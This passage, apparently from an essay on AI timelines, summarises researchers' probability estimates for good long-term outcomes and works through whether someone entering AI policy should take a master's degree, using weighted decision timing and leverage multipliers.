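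They estimate the value of each future by multiplying four probabilities. These are the chances that society avoids extreme concentration of power, avoids other catastrophes such as war and pandemics, gives influence to people with good enough values, and then reflects and cooperates well enough to act on those values. Taylor's figures for 2027 and 2035 are

0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21

0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.27.

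If the two dates are equally likely, then on these figures a person should work on the 2027 future only if they could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about 30% more there than in the 2035 future. On MacAskill's figures, the threshold is about 54%. Taylor and MacAskill think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet it. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend billions of dollars usefully in a year or two, so they should concentrate on dates nearer 2035. For work that would improve the future without reducing the risk of takeover, Taylor and MacAskill favour timelines of more than ten years. Such work is wasted if a takeover happens, and they think a takeover is less likely if AI comes late.

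The probabilities are guesses, and Taylor and MacAskill say their ranking of the futures could easily have been different if they had guessed on another day. But their general point doesn't depend on the guesses. Before choosing a timeline because of its danger, a person should also ask what preventing that danger would secure.

Delaney finds the reasons for short timelines slightly stronger overall and suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast. For the hypothetical forecaster who gave a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and 15% in 2028, that means planning for 2028, although the median is 2030. Greenblatt goes further and thinks most people should concentrate on short timelines, partly because of leverage and partly because he gives about a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years.

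### Whether to take a master's degree

A worked example in the post *Timelines to what?* shows most clearly how much these weights matter. A person who wants to influence AI policy can start an entry-level job in January 2027 or spend two years on a master's degree first. The degree would make them 40% more effective in each later year through 2036 and make no difference after that.

The simplest method is to treat a median date for transformative AI, such as the end of 2033, as a deadline. The person then works for seven years without the degree or five with it, and since 5 × 1.4 = 7, the two plans are equal.

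The post then replaces the single date with a spread of dates, which makes the degree the better choice by a small margin. If AI comes while the person is still studying, they lose less than two years of useful work, and if it comes after 2033, they have longer to benefit from the degree.

The post then questions whether the arrival of transformative AI is the right thing to measure, because people will make some of the decisions that shape its effects before it arrives and others afterwards. It uses Greenblatt's rough estimate of when the important decisions will happen: 15% before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036, and 40% later. Someone who starts work immediately is present for the first 60%. Someone who takes the degree misses the first 15% but is 1.4 times as effective for the next 45%, which is worth 1.4 × 45 = 63, so the degree now scores slightly higher than starting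 immediately.

Finally, the post adds leverage by multiplying the weight of the years before 2029 by three and dividing the weight of those after 2036 by three. The four weights become 45, 25, 20 and 13, or about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13% of the total. Starting work immediately is now worth 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, while the degree is still worth 63. The post compares starting immediately to turning up at a fire straight away with a weaker hose.

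The years after 2036 don't affect the choice, because the degree makes no difference by then. The result depends on the other years and on how much the degree helps.

| Assumptions | Weight before 2029 | Weight 2029–2036 | Start work now | Take the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for leverage | 15 | 45 | 60 | 63 |
| Early years count 1.2 times | 18 | 45 | 63 | 63 |
| Early years count 3 times | 45 | 45 | 90 | 63 |
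| Early years count 3 times, and the degree doubles effectiveness | 45 | 45 | 90 | 90 |

So the degree is the worse choice if work before 2029 is more than 1.2 times as valuable as later work. If early work is three times as valuable, the degree would have to double the person's effectiveness to break even. The post takes its multipliers from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and its writer says they may be completely wrong. But the conclusion is the same for any multiplier above 1.2.

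Forecast timelines have also shortened since Greenblatt gave his estimate. If someone now thinks that 25% of the important decisions will come before 2029 and 40% between 2029 and 2036, starting work is worth 65 and the degree 56, even without adjusting for leverage. For someone who thinks 10% will come before 2029 and 50% between 2029 and 2036, the degree is worth more, at 70 compared with 60 for starting work.

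The post's 44% for the years before 2029 is a planning weight, not a credence. It combines a guess about when decisions will be made with a guess about how much one person can affect them. If the student told Nadia it was the chance that AI will take over her work by then, she would buy a break clause she might not need.
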